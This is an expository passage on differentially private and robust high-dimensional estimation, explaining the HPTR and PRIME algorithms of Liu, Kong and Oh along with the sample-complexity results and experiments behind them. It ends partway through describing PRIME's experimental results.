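# Sewoong Oh's work joining differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions

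## Background: private estimates, corrupted data and the trouble with many dimensions

Mean estimation, a basic task in statistics, is estimating the average of an unknown distribution from n samples. When each sample is a list of d numbers, such as d measurements of one patient, the average is a point in d-dimensional space, and d can be in the hundreds or thousands. If the samples are records about people, a published average can leak information about individuals in the data, and some contributors may submit false records to push the average where they want it. Researchers mostly studied these two problems separately, the first as differential privacy and the second as robust statistics.

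Sewoong Oh, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote two papers combining differential privacy and robust statistics with Xiyang Liu and Weihao Kong. Sham Kakade joined them for the first. *Robust and Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presented PRIME, an algorithm that is private, tolerates false records and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem size. It also presented a second algorithm that needs fewer samples but takes exponential time, which makes it impractical beyond small cases. *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (Liu, Kong and Oh, 2022), which appeared at the learning-theory conference COLT, introduced HPTR, a general method for mean estimation, linear regression, covariance estimation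 and principal component analysis. HPTR also takes exponential time and is intended to find out how few samples suffice.

### The privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a property of randomised algorithms. Let S and S′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible outputs,

P(M(S) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ A) + δ.

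If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. An observer who sees the output cannot tell with much confidence whether it came from S or S′, so each person keeps plausible deniability. The guarantee is called "pure" when δ = 0 and "approximate" when δ > 0. A positive δ allows a small chance of a worse leak, so designers keep it tiny.

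Most of the difficulty in what follows comes from requiring the inequality to hold for every dataset, including bizarre ones that no plausible distribution would produce. The field uses two notions of neighbour. Neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record in the 2021 paper and by the replacement of one in the 2022 paper, but the choice makes little difference to the results.

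### Adding noise, or choosing at random

The simplest way to make a computation private is to blur its result. How much blur it needs depends on the sensitivity Δ of the computed quantity f, which is the most that one changed record can move it: the maximum of |f(S) − f(S′)| over all neighbouring pairs. The Laplace mechanism releases

f(S) + Lap(Δ/ε),

where Lap(b) is random noise with density (1/2b)·exp(−|x|/b). Changing one record shifts the centre of this distribution by at most Δ, and such a shift changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b) = e^ε, which is the pure guarantee. For a result with d coordinates, designers often use Gaussian noise. If Δ now measures the largest movement in ordinary Euclidean distance, noise of standard deviation Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε in each coordinate gives (ε, δ)-privacy for ε below 1.

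For the average of n numbers between 0 and R, the sensitivity is R/n, so the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. For numbers with no upper limit, the sensitivity is infinite, because changing one record can move the average by any amount. Private mean estimators therefore usually clip the data first, moving any point outside a ball of fixed radius to the nearest point in the ball.

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, works differently. The designer picks a score D_S(θ) that measures how badly a candidate answer θ fits the data, and the mechanism draws an answer at random with

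probability of θ proportional to exp(−ε·D_S(θ) / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that one changed record can alter the score of any candidate. One changed record can then alter the exponential by a factor of up to e^(ε/2), and the normalising constant by another e^(ε/2), which is why the formula has a 2 in it. To find a median this way, one could score θ by how far the number of records below it is from n/2. One replaced record changes that count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.1, a candidate 20 records off the middle is e times less likely than a perfect one. The candidates must lie in some bounded range, however, or the probabilities cannot add up to 1.

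### Counting samples

Theorists compare such methods by sample complexity, the number of samples needed to reach a target error ξ, usually up to constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the data are d-dimensional with variance 1 in every direction. Without privacy, the average of n samples is about √(d/n) from the true mean, so reaching error ξ takes about d/ξ² samples.

A rough calculation gives the price of privacy. Typical points of this kind lie about √d from the mean, so an analyst who knows roughly where the centre is can clip at a radius near √d without losing much. One changed record then moves the average by at most about 2√d/n. Gaussian noise scaled to that figure has size about √d/(nε) in each of d coordinates, and so a total length of about d/(nε). Keeping this below ξ takes d/(εξ) samples, and the whole bill is

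n ≈ d/ξ² + d/(εξ).

In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues cite earlier results that give this sample size when the covariance is known, along with lower bounds of the same form. With d = 100, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each term comes to 10,000, so privacy at that level doubles the sample size.

### Corrupted samples

The other half of the problem, robustness, requires a model of how data is corrupted, and both papers use a severe one. An adversary sees all n honest samples and replaces up to αn of them with any points it likes. The algorithm receives the result with no indication of which points are false. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this strong contamination and contrast it with Peter Huber's older model, in which the adversary adds false points without seeing the honest ones and cannot remove any.

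A robust estimator stays accurate under corruption, but no estimator can be perfectly accurate, however many samples it gets. If two Gaussians have means that differ by a small multiple of α, an adversary can choose false points for each that make the two contaminated distributions identical. No algorithm can then tell which mean is correct, so an error of order α is unavoidable. For the wider class of sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, the unavoidable error rises to order α√log(1/α), because two such distributions may differ only in a tail that holds an α share of the probability and lies about √log(1/α) standard deviations from the mean.

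In one dimension, the median comes close to this limit for Gaussian data. An adversary who moves 5 percent of the records from the low side to the high side shifts the median only to the original 55th percentile, about 0.13 standard deviations away. The same adversary could shift the average by any amount by changing a single record.

### Propose-test-release

A robust estimator barely responds to a few false records, and a private estimator must similarly barely respond to any one person's record. Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, were the first to build on this resemblance. They argued that robust estimators make "an excellent starting point" for private ones, since the designers of robust methods had already done much of the work of making statistics insensitive. But robust estimators are guaranteed to be insensitive only with high probability, on data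 from a reasonably well-behaved distribution, while privacy has to hold on every dataset.

The median can change far more in the worst case than it does on typical data. Consider 101 records, each between 0 and some large R, of which 51 equal 0 and 50 equal R. The median is 0, but changing a single 0 to R moves it to R. If the range has no limit, the sensitivity of the median is therefore infinite, like that of the mean. But on a typical sample of n records from a Gaussian, changing one record moves the median at most as far as an adjacent value in sorted order, a distance of order 1/n. This sensitivity, measured around one given dataset, is called the local sensitivity.

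Adding noise in proportion to the local sensitivity is not private. A dataset with 52 zeros and 49 copies of R has a median of 0 whichever single record changes, so its local sensitivity is 0 and the method would add no noise. Its neighbour with 51 zeros has local sensitivity R, so the method would add a great deal of noise. Anyone who sees an answer far from 0 therefore knows which of the two datasets produced it.

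Dwork and Lei solved this with a three-step method called propose-test-release. In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues give a streamlined form, which works as follows for a robust statistic f.

1. Propose a bound Δ on the local sensitivity, using only what one expects of the distribution.
2. Compute m, the number of records one would have to change to reach a dataset whose local sensitivity is Δ or more. Add noise Lap(2/ε) to m. If the noisy value is below (2/ε)·log(1/δ), stop and give no answer.
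3. Otherwise release f(S) + Lap(2Δ/ε).

The test is private because changing one record changes m by at most 1. It uses half of ε, and the release uses the other half. An unsafe dataset, with m = 0, can still pass if the noise happens to be large, but the threshold keeps the probability of that below δ. For ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is about 55, so the method is likely to answer only if the dataset is at least about 55 records away from an unsafe one.

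The original median algorithm differs slightly. It first makes a private estimate s of the spread of the data, cuts the line into bins of width s/n^(1/3), and counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin. If a noisy version of that count is too small, it repeats the test with the bins shifted by half a width, and after a second failure it gives no answer. If the noisy count is large enough, it adds noise on the scale of one bin to the median. With a million standard Gaussian samples, the bins are about 0.013 wide and the required count is about 193. In at least one of the two sets of bins, the median is a quarter of a bin or more from both edges, so over 1,300 records lie between it and each edge. The test therefore passes easily, and the noise is small compared with the spread of the data.

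In a longer draft with the same title, Dwork and Lei (2008) argue that it is acceptable for a method to return no answer. If deleting one sample would double a statistic, they reason, the statistic does not describe the dataset as a whole, and there is little point in insisting on a value. That seems right for their purpose, since they wanted to guarantee accuracy only when the statistical assumptions hold. Smooth sensitivity, an earlier approach by Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith, always returns an answer, but Dwork and Lei point out that for the median a single extreme outlier can make its noise enormous.

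They obtained private versions of the interquartile range, the median, the trimmed mean (the average after discarding a fixed share of the largest and smallest values) and linear regression. Extending the method to many dimensions proved harder. The number m is easy to compute for the median of one-dimensional data, but in general computing it requires searching over all possible datasets. Liu and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that applying the method directly to high-dimensional data can require many extra samples, even with unlimited computing time.

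### Why privacy alone does not protect a mean

Because privacy limits the influence of each record, a private estimator is robust to a handful of false records, but not to many. Under pure privacy, changing k records can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten records allow a factor of about 2.7, which still constrains the output. In a dataset of 20,000, a corrupted fraction α of 0.05 means 1,000 false records and a factor of e^100, which is too large to usefully limit the output. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, make the general point that private estimators are usually insensitive to a small number of changed records, whereas robust ones can often withstand a constant fraction.

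In high dimensions an adversary can exploit this without submitting any record that looks odd. The squared distance of an honest point from the mean is a sum of d terms that each average 1, so for Gaussian data nearly all honest points lie close to √d from the mean. With d = 100, that is 10 standard deviations, give or take about 0.7. A false point at distance 10 is therefore at a typical distance, and any rule that removed it for being too far out would also remove a large share of the honest data.

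If the adversary places all αn false points at distance √d in the same direction, each pulls the average that way by √d/n, and together they shift it by about α√d. Diakonikolas and Kane use this example to explain why removing outliers one at a time fails. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) describes the same tight cluster, with a bias of the same order, in Huber's weaker model, where the adversary cannot see the data.

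Clipping does not protect a private estimator from false points placed about √d from the mean in a single direction. A clipping radius near √d, chosen to leave the honest points unchanged, leaves the false ones unchanged too. The noise added for privacy has mean zero, so it does not correct the resulting shift. Ignoring constants, for d = 100 and a corrupted fraction α = 0.05, the false points move the estimate by α√d = 0.5 standard deviations, while a good robust estimator has an error near α√log(1/α), or about 0.09. At d = 10,000 the shift grows to 5 standard deviations, while the robust estimator's error stays the same.

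Robust estimators can do this because the coordinated points, though unremarkable individually, stand out as a group. They make up 5 percent of the data and lie 10 standard deviations out in the same direction, which raises the variance along that direction from 1 to about 5.7. Diakonikolas and Kane show that an algorithm can find such a direction efficiently and thin out the points responsible. This check misses false points scattered in random directions, but they do little harm because their effects largely cancel.

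Robustness does not guarantee privacy, though, because a typical robust estimator adds no noise, and its exact output can reveal whether a particular record was in the data. It is also not obvious how to combine robustness and privacy, because one person's record can change which points the estimator discards, and that choice must also be private.

The polynomial-time robust estimators in the survey reach their error of α√log(1/α) with about d/α² samples. For a target error ξ close to α, this is roughly the d/ξ² samples that any estimator needs, with or without an adversary. Robustness by itself therefore requires almost no extra samples, while privacy by itself adds d/(εξ). In their 2021 paper, Liu and colleagues ask whether achieving both requires more samples than achieving privacy alone.

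## HPTR: private estimation from trimmed means, and the samples it needs

With unlimited computing time, a private mean estimator can also be made robust without extra samples, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues proved this in their 2021 paper for sub-Gaussian data with known covariance, using an exponential-time estimator. HPTR, the method in the 2022 paper, does not require a known covariance and also covers three other problems. Both methods score candidate answers with trimmed means and depend on a property called resilience.

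### The 2021 estimator

A dataset is resilient if deleting any small fraction of its points moves its mean only slightly. Formally, it is resilient with parameters α and ρ around a point μ if every subset containing at least a 1 − α fraction of the points has a mean within ρ of μ. For a large standard Gaussian sample in one dimension with α = 0.1, the worst deletion removes the largest tenth of the values and moves the mean by about 0.2. In d dimensions, sub-Gaussian samples are resilient with ρ of order α√log(1/α) once the sample size n reaches roughly d/α². A cluster of αn false points at distance √d breaks this resilience because deleting the cluster moves the mean by about α√d.

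The 2021 estimator takes data with variance 1 in every direction and works in three steps.

1. Find roughly where the data lie, using a private histogram of each coordinate. Clip every point to a ball around that place, with a radius of √d times a logarithmic factor.
2. Since some records may be false, search all subsets that hold a 1 − 2α share of the data for the most resilient one. Record how far the worst deletion moves its mean and add Laplace noise. If the total exceeds 2α√log(1/α), give no answer.
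3. Otherwise, draw an estimate from the ball by the exponential mechanism.

To score a candidate μ̂ in the last step, the algorithm projects the data onto a line, discards the top 3α fraction and the bottom 3α fraction of the values, and averages the rest. It then measures the gap between this trimmed mean and the projection of μ̂. The score is the largest such gap over all directions.

With an α share of the data corrupted, the estimator has an error of order α√log(1/α), given

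n ≈ d/α² + (d + √d·log(1/δ))/(αε)

samples. A private estimator needs about d/α² + d/(αε) samples for that accuracy even on clean data. The adversary therefore adds nothing to the bill unless δ is so small that log(1/δ) exceeds √d. For d = 1,000 and δ = 10^−6, log(1/δ) is about 14 and √d is about 32.

### Why one record barely moves a trimmed mean

The exponential mechanism must spread out its answers more when a single record can change the score more. The result above therefore depends on the low sensitivity of trimmed means, which follows from resilience by a short proof.

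Project a resilient dataset onto one direction, and choose units in which the true mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Let t be the average of the largest αn values and r the average of the rest. The average of the whole dataset is then αt + (1 − α)r. Resilience keeps both this average and r within ρ of 0, so αt is at most ρ + (1 − α)ρ, which gives

t ≤ (2 − α)ρ/α.

For sub-Gaussian data, ρ is of order α√log(1/α), so the α cancels and t is at most of order √log(1/α). The values that survive trimming are no larger than the smallest value in the upper tail, which is no larger than that tail's average. They therefore all lie below a limit of order √log(1/α), and by the same argument for the lower tail, they all lie above the negative of that limit.

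If one record is replaced, at most one survivor changes, and its replacement comes from the same short range or its edge. The trimmed mean therefore moves by at most about √log(1/α)/n. In a large Gaussian sample with α = 0.1, the survivors lie between about −1.28 and 1.28, so replacing one record moves the average of the remaining 0.8n values by at most about 3.2/n, even if the new record is a million standard deviations out.

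Working in one dimension at a time is essential because it keeps the sensitivity low. An uncorrupted point typically lies √d from the mean, so an estimator that handles whole points has to keep points that far out, and replacing one of them can move its estimate by about √d/n. When the data are projected onto the direction of such a point, the point lies √d standard deviations out, and trimming discards it. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the sensitivity is about 32/n for the high-dimensional estimate and 1.5/n for the trimmed means, ignoring constants.

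The trimmed mean's low sensitivity is only local, like the median's. If half the records equal 0 and half equal a large value R, changing one record can move the trimmed mean by about R/n. The 2021 estimator guards against such datasets with its resilience check, and HPTR uses a more general test.

### HPTR step by step

An analyst rarely knows the covariance matrix Σ of the data. The sensible measure is then Mahalanobis error, the length of Σ^(−1/2)(μ̂ − μ), which measures the error in each direction in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction. Liu and colleagues say that estimating Σ privately and then rescaling takes about d²/ξ² + d²/(εξ) samples. Even a cruder private estimate of Σ, which only limits the largest error over all directions, takes at least about d^(3/2) samples, according to *Dimension-free Private Mean Estimation for Anisotropic Distributions* (2024).

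HPTR avoids estimating Σ by means of an identity. The Mahalanobis error equals the maximum, over all directions v of length 1, of

(⟨v, μ̂⟩ − μ_v)/σ_v,

where ⟨v, μ̂⟩ is the projection of μ̂ onto v, and μ_v and σ_v are the true mean and standard deviation of the projected data. Replacing μ_v and σ_v with their trimmed versions gives a score D_S(μ̂) that the algorithm can compute from the dataset S. Because the score now involves a variance, resilience has to cover variances too: deleting an α share of the points may change the variance in any direction by at most a small fraction ρ₂.

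A dataset is unsafe if it has a neighbour for which the random draw in step 3 below violates the privacy inequality with parameters ε/2 and δ/2. HPTR runs as follows.

1. **Propose** a sensitivity bound Δ and a cutoff τ. For the mean, Δ = 110ρ/(αn) and τ = 42ρ.
2. **Test** the data. Compute m, the smallest number of changed records that turns S into an unsafe dataset. If m + Lap(2/ε) < (2/ε)·log(2/δ), stop and give no answer.
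3. **Release** a random θ, with density proportional to exp(−ε·D_S(θ)/4Δ) among candidates with D_S(θ) ≤ τ and zero elsewhere.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the threshold in step 2 is about 29 records. The analyst chooses Δ and τ from the assumed family of distributions and the target error, because choosing them from the data could leak information. The original propose-test-release measures how far the data are from a dataset with high local sensitivity, while HPTR measures how far they are from one where the privacy inequality fails.

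The cutoff τ gives the exponential mechanism the bounded set of candidates it needs, with a shape that depends on the data. It also limits the sensitivity of the score. One record can alter the trimmed standard deviation in the denominator, which changes the score more for candidates farther from the mean.

However, the cutoff makes pure privacy impossible. A candidate just inside it for S may be just outside it for a neighbouring dataset, so it can be a possible output for only one of the two. The parameter δ has to cover these borderline cases.

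The proof of privacy follows that of the original method. The noisy test uses half of ε and lets an unsafe dataset through with probability below δ/2. On a safe dataset, the release satisfies the inequality with ε/2 and δ/2 by definition. Together these give (ε, δ)-privacy for every dataset. Only the accuracy guarantee needs an assumption about the data. The University of Washington's *Lecture 16* (2025) describes this as worst-case privacy and average-case utility.

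Brown and colleagues introduced the safety test in *Covariance-Aware Private Mean Estimation Without Private Covariance Estimation* (2021). They scored candidates by Tukey depth, the smallest number of records on one side of any flat cut through the candidate. Changing one record changes this count by at most 1 on any dataset, so their test only had to confirm that neighbouring datasets allow nearly the same candidates. Their guarantee for this score requires exactly Gaussian data. For sub-Gaussian data, they proposed a second estimator, which adds noise shaped like the data's own covariance. Its privacy term is d/(ε²ξ), ten times HPTR's d/(εξ) when ε = 0.1.

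### Why good data pass the test

Liu and colleagues also had to show that resilient data pass the test, because a private method that often refused to answer would be useless. To pass with probability 1 − ζ, a dataset needs a margin m of at least (2/ε)·log(4/(δζ)), which is about 40 records for ε = 1, δ = 10^−6 and ζ = 0.01. The privacy inequality must therefore hold around every dataset that differs from S in up to 40 records.

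Such a dataset is S with a fraction 40/n of its records corrupted, and trimmed statistics tolerate corruption. HPTR trims a fraction 2α/5.5 of the data from each end. If at most 1.5α/5.5 of the data is corrupted, each trimmed tail still contains uncorrupted points making up at least 0.5α/5.5 of the data. Resilience limits how far out the average of those points can lie, so the points left after trimming lie in a short range. The sensitivity of the score therefore stays below Δ, and the test passes. This argument needs the 40 records to be a small fraction of αn, which requires n to be at least of order log(1/(δζ))/(αε).

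HPTR needs no additional step to resist an adversary, because the trimming that keeps its sensitivity low also limits the influence of corrupted records. If up to a fraction α/5.5 of a resilient dataset is corrupted, HPTR's Mahalanobis error is still at most 32ρ with probability 1 − ζ, provided n is at least a constant times (d + log(1/(δζ)))/(αε). For sub-Gaussian data, this error is of order α√log(1/α), close to the unavoidable minimum.

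The constants are poor, though. The proof assumes that α is at most 0.015, so it applies only when at most about 0.27 percent of records are false, and its limit of 0.0005 on ρ₂ lowers that figure much further. Liu and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error and sample size grow, but we can infer little from it about how HPTR would perform on a particular dataset.

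### From sensitivity to sample size

Comparing the volumes of two regions of candidates gives the number of samples the release step needs. The inner region contains candidates whose Mahalanobis distance from the true mean is at most some multiple of ρ, and the outer region contains those farther out but still inside the cutoff. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, and all the radii are fixed multiples of ρ, so the outer region's volume is at most e^(Cd) times the inner region's, for some constant C.

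Each outer candidate's score is higher than an inner one's by some multiple of ρ, so the exponential mechanism multiplies its density by exp(−c·ερ/Δ) relative to an inner one's, where c is another constant. Since Δ is proportional to ρ/(αn), the ρ cancels and the factor becomes exp(−c′·εαn). The draw almost always lands near the true mean once this reduction outweighs e^(Cd), which happens when n exceeds a constant times d/(αε).

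If the sensitivity were √d/n, the same calculation would give a requirement of about d^(3/2)/(ερ) samples. Resilience requires about d/α² samples, which brings the total for sub-Gaussian data to d/α² + d/(αε). On clean data, the analyst sets α equal to the target error ξ, up to a logarithmic factor, so the total becomes d/ξ² + d/(εξ).

Heavier tails change only the relation between α and ξ. A distribution is hypercontractive if, in every direction, its k-th moment is at most a constant times the k-th power of its standard deviation. Samples from such a distribution are not resilient, but changing a small fraction of extreme points makes them so, and HPTR can treat the changed points as corruption. The resulting ρ is of order α^(1−1/k). Setting this equal to ξ gives α = ξ^(1+1/(k−1)), so the privacy term d/(αε) becomes d/(εξ^(1+1/(k−1))). For k = 4 and ξ = 0.1, this term is a little over twice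 its sub-Gaussian value, ignoring constants.

### Four problems, and where the bounds meet

To apply HPTR to another problem, the analyst writes the target error as a maximum over one-dimensional quantities, replaces those quantities with trimmed versions, and works out how resilient the data are. Linear regression, for instance, models a number y as ⟨x, β⟩ plus noise, where x is a vector of d inputs. If a candidate β̂ is correct, its prediction errors are uncorrelated with the inputs in every direction. The score is therefore the largest trimmed average of ⟨v, x⟩·(y − ⟨x, β̂⟩) over directions v, divided by trimmed estimates of the spread of the inputs and of the noise.

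The table gives the sample sizes up to constants and logarithmic factors, where L is log(1/δ). "Heavy-tailed" means hypercontractive with a k-th moment, and the regression rows assume the noise is independent of the inputs. For regression, ξ is the extra prediction error relative to the noise. For principal component analysis, which estimates the direction of greatest variance, ξ is the share of that variance the answer misses.

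| Problem | Data | Samples that suffice for HPTR | Lower bound for any private method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sub-Gaussian | d/ξ² + d/(εξ) | d/ξ² + d/(εξ) |
| Mean | Heavy-tailed | d/ξ² + d/(εξ^(1+1/(k−1))) | d/ξ² + min(d, L)/(εξ^(1+1/(k−1))) |
| Regression | Sub-Gaussian | d/ξ² + d/(εξ) | d/ξ² + d/(εξ), in the preprint only |
| Regression | Heavy-tailed | d/ξ² + d/(εξ^(1+1/(k−1))) | d/ξ² + d/(εξ), in the preprint only |
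| Covariance | Gaussian | d²/ξ² + d²/(εξ) | d²/ξ² + min(d², L)/(εξ) |
| Covariance | Heavy-tailed | None stated | None stated |
| Principal component | Sub-Gaussian | d/ξ² + d/(εξ) | d/ξ² + min(d, L)/(εξ) |
| Principal component | Heavy-tailed | d/ξ^(2+2/(k−2)) + d/(εξ^(1+2/(k−2))) | d/ξ² + min(d, L)/(εξ^(1+2/(k−2))) |

For regression and principal component analysis, the best earlier private methods that assumed nothing about the data's distribution had a privacy term of d^(3/2)/(εξ). Assuming independent samples from a well-behaved distribution saves a factor of √d, or about 32 when d = 1,000. Two earlier regression methods also made such an assumption, but a 2019 method by Tony Cai and colleagues in effect requires the analyst to know the covariance, and Dwork and Lei proved only that theirs approaches the right answer as n goes to infinity. HPTR has no such advantage for covariance estimation.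 Liu and colleagues cite an earlier exponential-time method with a similar bound and a polynomial-time one with a similar guarantee. They state no heavy-tailed result for covariance because the error would involve fourth moments and be hard to interpret.

The upper bounds assume that log(1/δ) is at most of order d, which ordinary choices of δ satisfy in high dimensions. The lower bounds that contain a minimum match the upper bounds only if δ is as small as e^(−d), or e^(−d²) for covariance. With d = 1,000 and δ = 10^−6, log(1/δ) is about 14, so the privacy terms in the upper and lower bounds for principal component analysis differ by a factor of about 70. Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difficulty of proving lower bounds when δ is positive, and point to newer techniques by Gautam Kamath and colleagues that give a tight bound for mean estimation for any δ up to ε. Optimality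 is clearest for the sub-Gaussian mean, whose lower bound already holds for δ up to about √d/n.

Two other gaps do not depend on δ. For heavy-tailed principal component analysis, the first terms differ by a factor of ξ^(−2/(k−2)), about 3 for k = 6 and ξ = 0.1. For heavy-tailed regression, the lower bound on the privacy term has the smaller sub-Gaussian exponent. In the first preprint, Liu and colleagues took both regression lower bounds from a 2019 work by Cai and colleagues and acknowledged that the heavy-tailed one does not match. The COLT version omits the claim of a matching bound for sub-Gaussian regression.

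HPTR is impractical to run because the test has to search through the datasets near S and the score requires a search over all directions. Liu and colleagues present it as a conceptual algorithm, which one could implement in exponential time by following Brown and colleagues. For the similar 2021 estimator, Liu and colleagues estimate that the random draw alone takes about nd·(√log(dn/ζ)/α)^d operations. With 10 dimensions, 10,000 samples, α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, that is about 10^21. The resilience check also takes time exponential in n. Other researchers have since obtained optimal private estimators for some of these problems in other ways. Asi and colleagues convert robust estimators into private ones, and *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives algorithms that are also fast.

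## PRIME and later algorithms that run in polynomial time

PRIME, the polynomial-time algorithm in the 2021 paper, is a private version of filtering, the standard fast method in robust statistics. Unlike the exponential-time estimators, it can run in high dimensions, but its privacy term is larger by a factor of √d. Later algorithms removed that factor for mean estimation. Oh and others also found fast private methods for principal component analysis and regression, though not all of these are robust to corrupted data.

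### Ordinary filtering

A filter removes suspicious points in rounds. In the version that Liu and colleagues start from, each round has four steps.

1. Find the direction v in which the remaining points have the largest variance.
2. Score each point x by τ = ⟨v, x − x̄⟩², its squared distance from the current average x̄ along v.
3. Draw a random number Z between 0 and 1.
4. Among the 2α share of points with the largest scores, remove those that score at least Z times the maximum.

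The rounds stop when no direction has a variance much above 1, and the average of the remaining points is the estimate. This works because false points cannot move the average far without increasing the variance in some direction.

The random threshold makes a point's chance of removal proportional to its score, so most of the points removed are false whenever false points account for most of the total score. In the earlier example, a cluster containing 5 percent of the data lies 10 standard deviations out and shifts the average 0.5 standard deviations towards it. Each false point then scores about 90, while an honest point scores about 1.25 on average. The false points account for nearly four-fifths of the total score, so the filter removes roughly four or more false points for each honest one.

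Making this private is difficult because one record can change which points survive. With Z = 0.5 in the example, the threshold is 45 and the filter removes the whole cluster. Replacing one honest record with one that scores 10,000 raises the threshold to 5,000, so the filter removes that record and keeps the cluster. A changed record can also tilt the direction v, and these effects accumulate over the rounds, so nobody can usefully bound the sensitivity of the final average.

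The usual way to make an algorithm with many rounds private is to make its state private after each round. When training a neural network privately, for example, the algorithm adds noise to its state, which is a list of numbers. But a filter's state is a set of data points, which no small amount of noise can make private. Liu and colleagues point out that Aditya Dhar and Jason Huang's earlier attempt at private and robust mean estimation miscalculated the sensitivity and could therefore violate its privacy guarantee.

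### Keeping the set secret

Liu and colleagues keep the surviving set secret and release only noisy statistics about it. Their first algorithm, like their exponential-time estimator, begins by privately locating the data and clipping every point. This algorithm clips to a box whose side B is a constant times √log(dn). In each round, it releases noisy versions of the number of surviving points, their average, their largest variance in any direction, and that direction. It then uses the noisy average and direction to score points for the next filter.

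The privacy proof treats the centres, directions and thresholds of past rounds as fixed, public values. If the filter uses the same values on two neighbouring datasets, the sets it leaves still differ in at most one record, however many rounds it runs.

In one round, with the centre and direction fixed, each point's score depends on that point alone, so replacing record a with a′ changes no other score. The replacement can affect another record only by pushing it out of the top 2α share. Suppose a′ enters that share and pushes out b. If b scored high enough to be removed from the first dataset, then a′, which scores at least as high, is removed from the second. The first set of survivors then contains a but not b, and the second contains b but not a′, so the two sets still differ by one replacement. The argument also requires the algorithm to break ties the same way on both datasets.

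Because neighbouring datasets stay neighbours, each released statistic needs only enough noise to mask one changed record. But the threshold can no longer depend on the highest score in the data, so Liu and colleagues replace that maximum with dB², the highest score that any point in the box could have.

### From d rounds to (log d)²

This fixed threshold makes progress slow. With d = 100, a million samples and a failure probability of 0.01, dB² is about 147,000. A false point that scores 90 has a 0.06 percent chance of being removed in each round, so the cluster in the example would remain for about 1,600 rounds on average. Even with a better threshold, false points spread over d perpendicular directions could require about d rounds, because each round checks only one direction.

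Extra rounds cost samples because they share the privacy allowance. With T rounds, each can use only about ε/√T, ignoring logarithms. The most expensive statistic is the direction of largest variance, which the algorithm computes from a noisy d × d covariance matrix. A clipped point can be about √d long, so one record can change the matrix by about d/n. Noise of that size in every entry can distort the variance in the worst direction by √d times as much, or d^1.5/n, divided by the round's share of ε. To detect excess variance of order α, the filter therefore needs about

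n ≈ d^1.5·√T/(αε)

samples. With T close to d, this is d²/(αε), which is the privacy term that Liu and colleagues prove for their first algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors.

PRIME reduces T to about (log d)² with two changes. The first is to score points in many directions at once, by a technique called matrix multiplicative weights, which Yihe Dong, Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li had used in a non-private filter. The score becomes

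τ = (x − x̄)ᵀ U (x − x̄), with U proportional to exp(c·Σ_r (Cov_r − I)),

where Cov_r is the noisy covariance matrix from round r, I is the identity matrix, and the scaling makes the diagonal entries of U add up to 1. Directions with excess variance get exponentially more weight. A very large c puts all the weight on the worst direction, as in the ordinary filter, and c = 0 weights all directions equally. With a suitable value in between, about log d rounds reduce the largest variance by a constant factor, and about log d repetitions bring it close enough to 1.

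The second change is a threshold that adapts to the data. Dong and colleagues also adapt theirs, but decide on each point with separate randomness, which makes the surviving set too sensitive. PRIME removes points that score above ρZ, with one random Z for all points and one privately chosen number ρ. It takes the largest ρ for which

Σ (τ − ρ) over points with τ > ρ is at least 0.31·Σ (τ − 1) over all points.

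PRIME estimates ρ from a noisy histogram of the scores, with bins that double in width so that it needs only about log(dB²) of them. The condition guarantees that each round removes a fixed share of the excess score, and taking the largest such ρ helps keep genuine points. For the cluster above, scored along its own direction, ρ is about 61. Every false point has a higher score than that, so PRIME removes the whole cluster in one round.

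With these changes, PRIME has an error of order α√log(1/α), with probability 0.9, given

n ≈ d/α² + d^1.5·log(1/δ)/(αε)

samples. For d = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the privacy term is about 632,000, against 20,000 at the statistical optimum. Both totals also include d/α² = 100,000. The theorem covers only corrupted fractions below an unspecified constant smaller than 0.1, so these figures illustrate the growth rate and do not guarantee anything for this case.

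PRIME takes about d³ + nd² operations, or roughly 7 × 10^11 in this example, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. A variant called PRIME-HT requires only that the distribution's variance be at most 1 in every direction. It has the same privacy term and an error of order √α, the best possible for that class of distributions.

Liu and colleagues did not know whether the extra √d was avoidable. Fast robust estimators relied on finding directions of high variance, and earlier work had shown that doing this privately takes about d^1.5 samples when the points have length √d. But no one had proved that a robust private estimator must find those directions.

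### How PRIME performed

Liu and colleagues compared PRIME with Gautam Kamath and colleagues' private mean estimator, which has no defence against corruption. They used synthetic data in which uncorrupted points came from a standard Gaussian and corrupted points from a Gaussian centred at 1.5 in every coordinate. In the three main settings, n was a million and δ was 0.01.

In the first setting, 5 percent of the points were false, ε was 20 and the dimension varied up to 100. The undefended estimator's error grew with the dimension, while PRIME's stayed constant. That growth fits the theory, since a cluster like this shifts an ordinary average by 0.05 × 1.5√d, or 0.75 at d = 100.

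In the second setting, ε was still 20, but only 0.1 percent of the points were false. Both errors then grew with d, because PRIME's error was mostly ordinary sampling error. At d = 100, the sampling error is about 0.01, and the false points would shift an undefended average by only 0.015.

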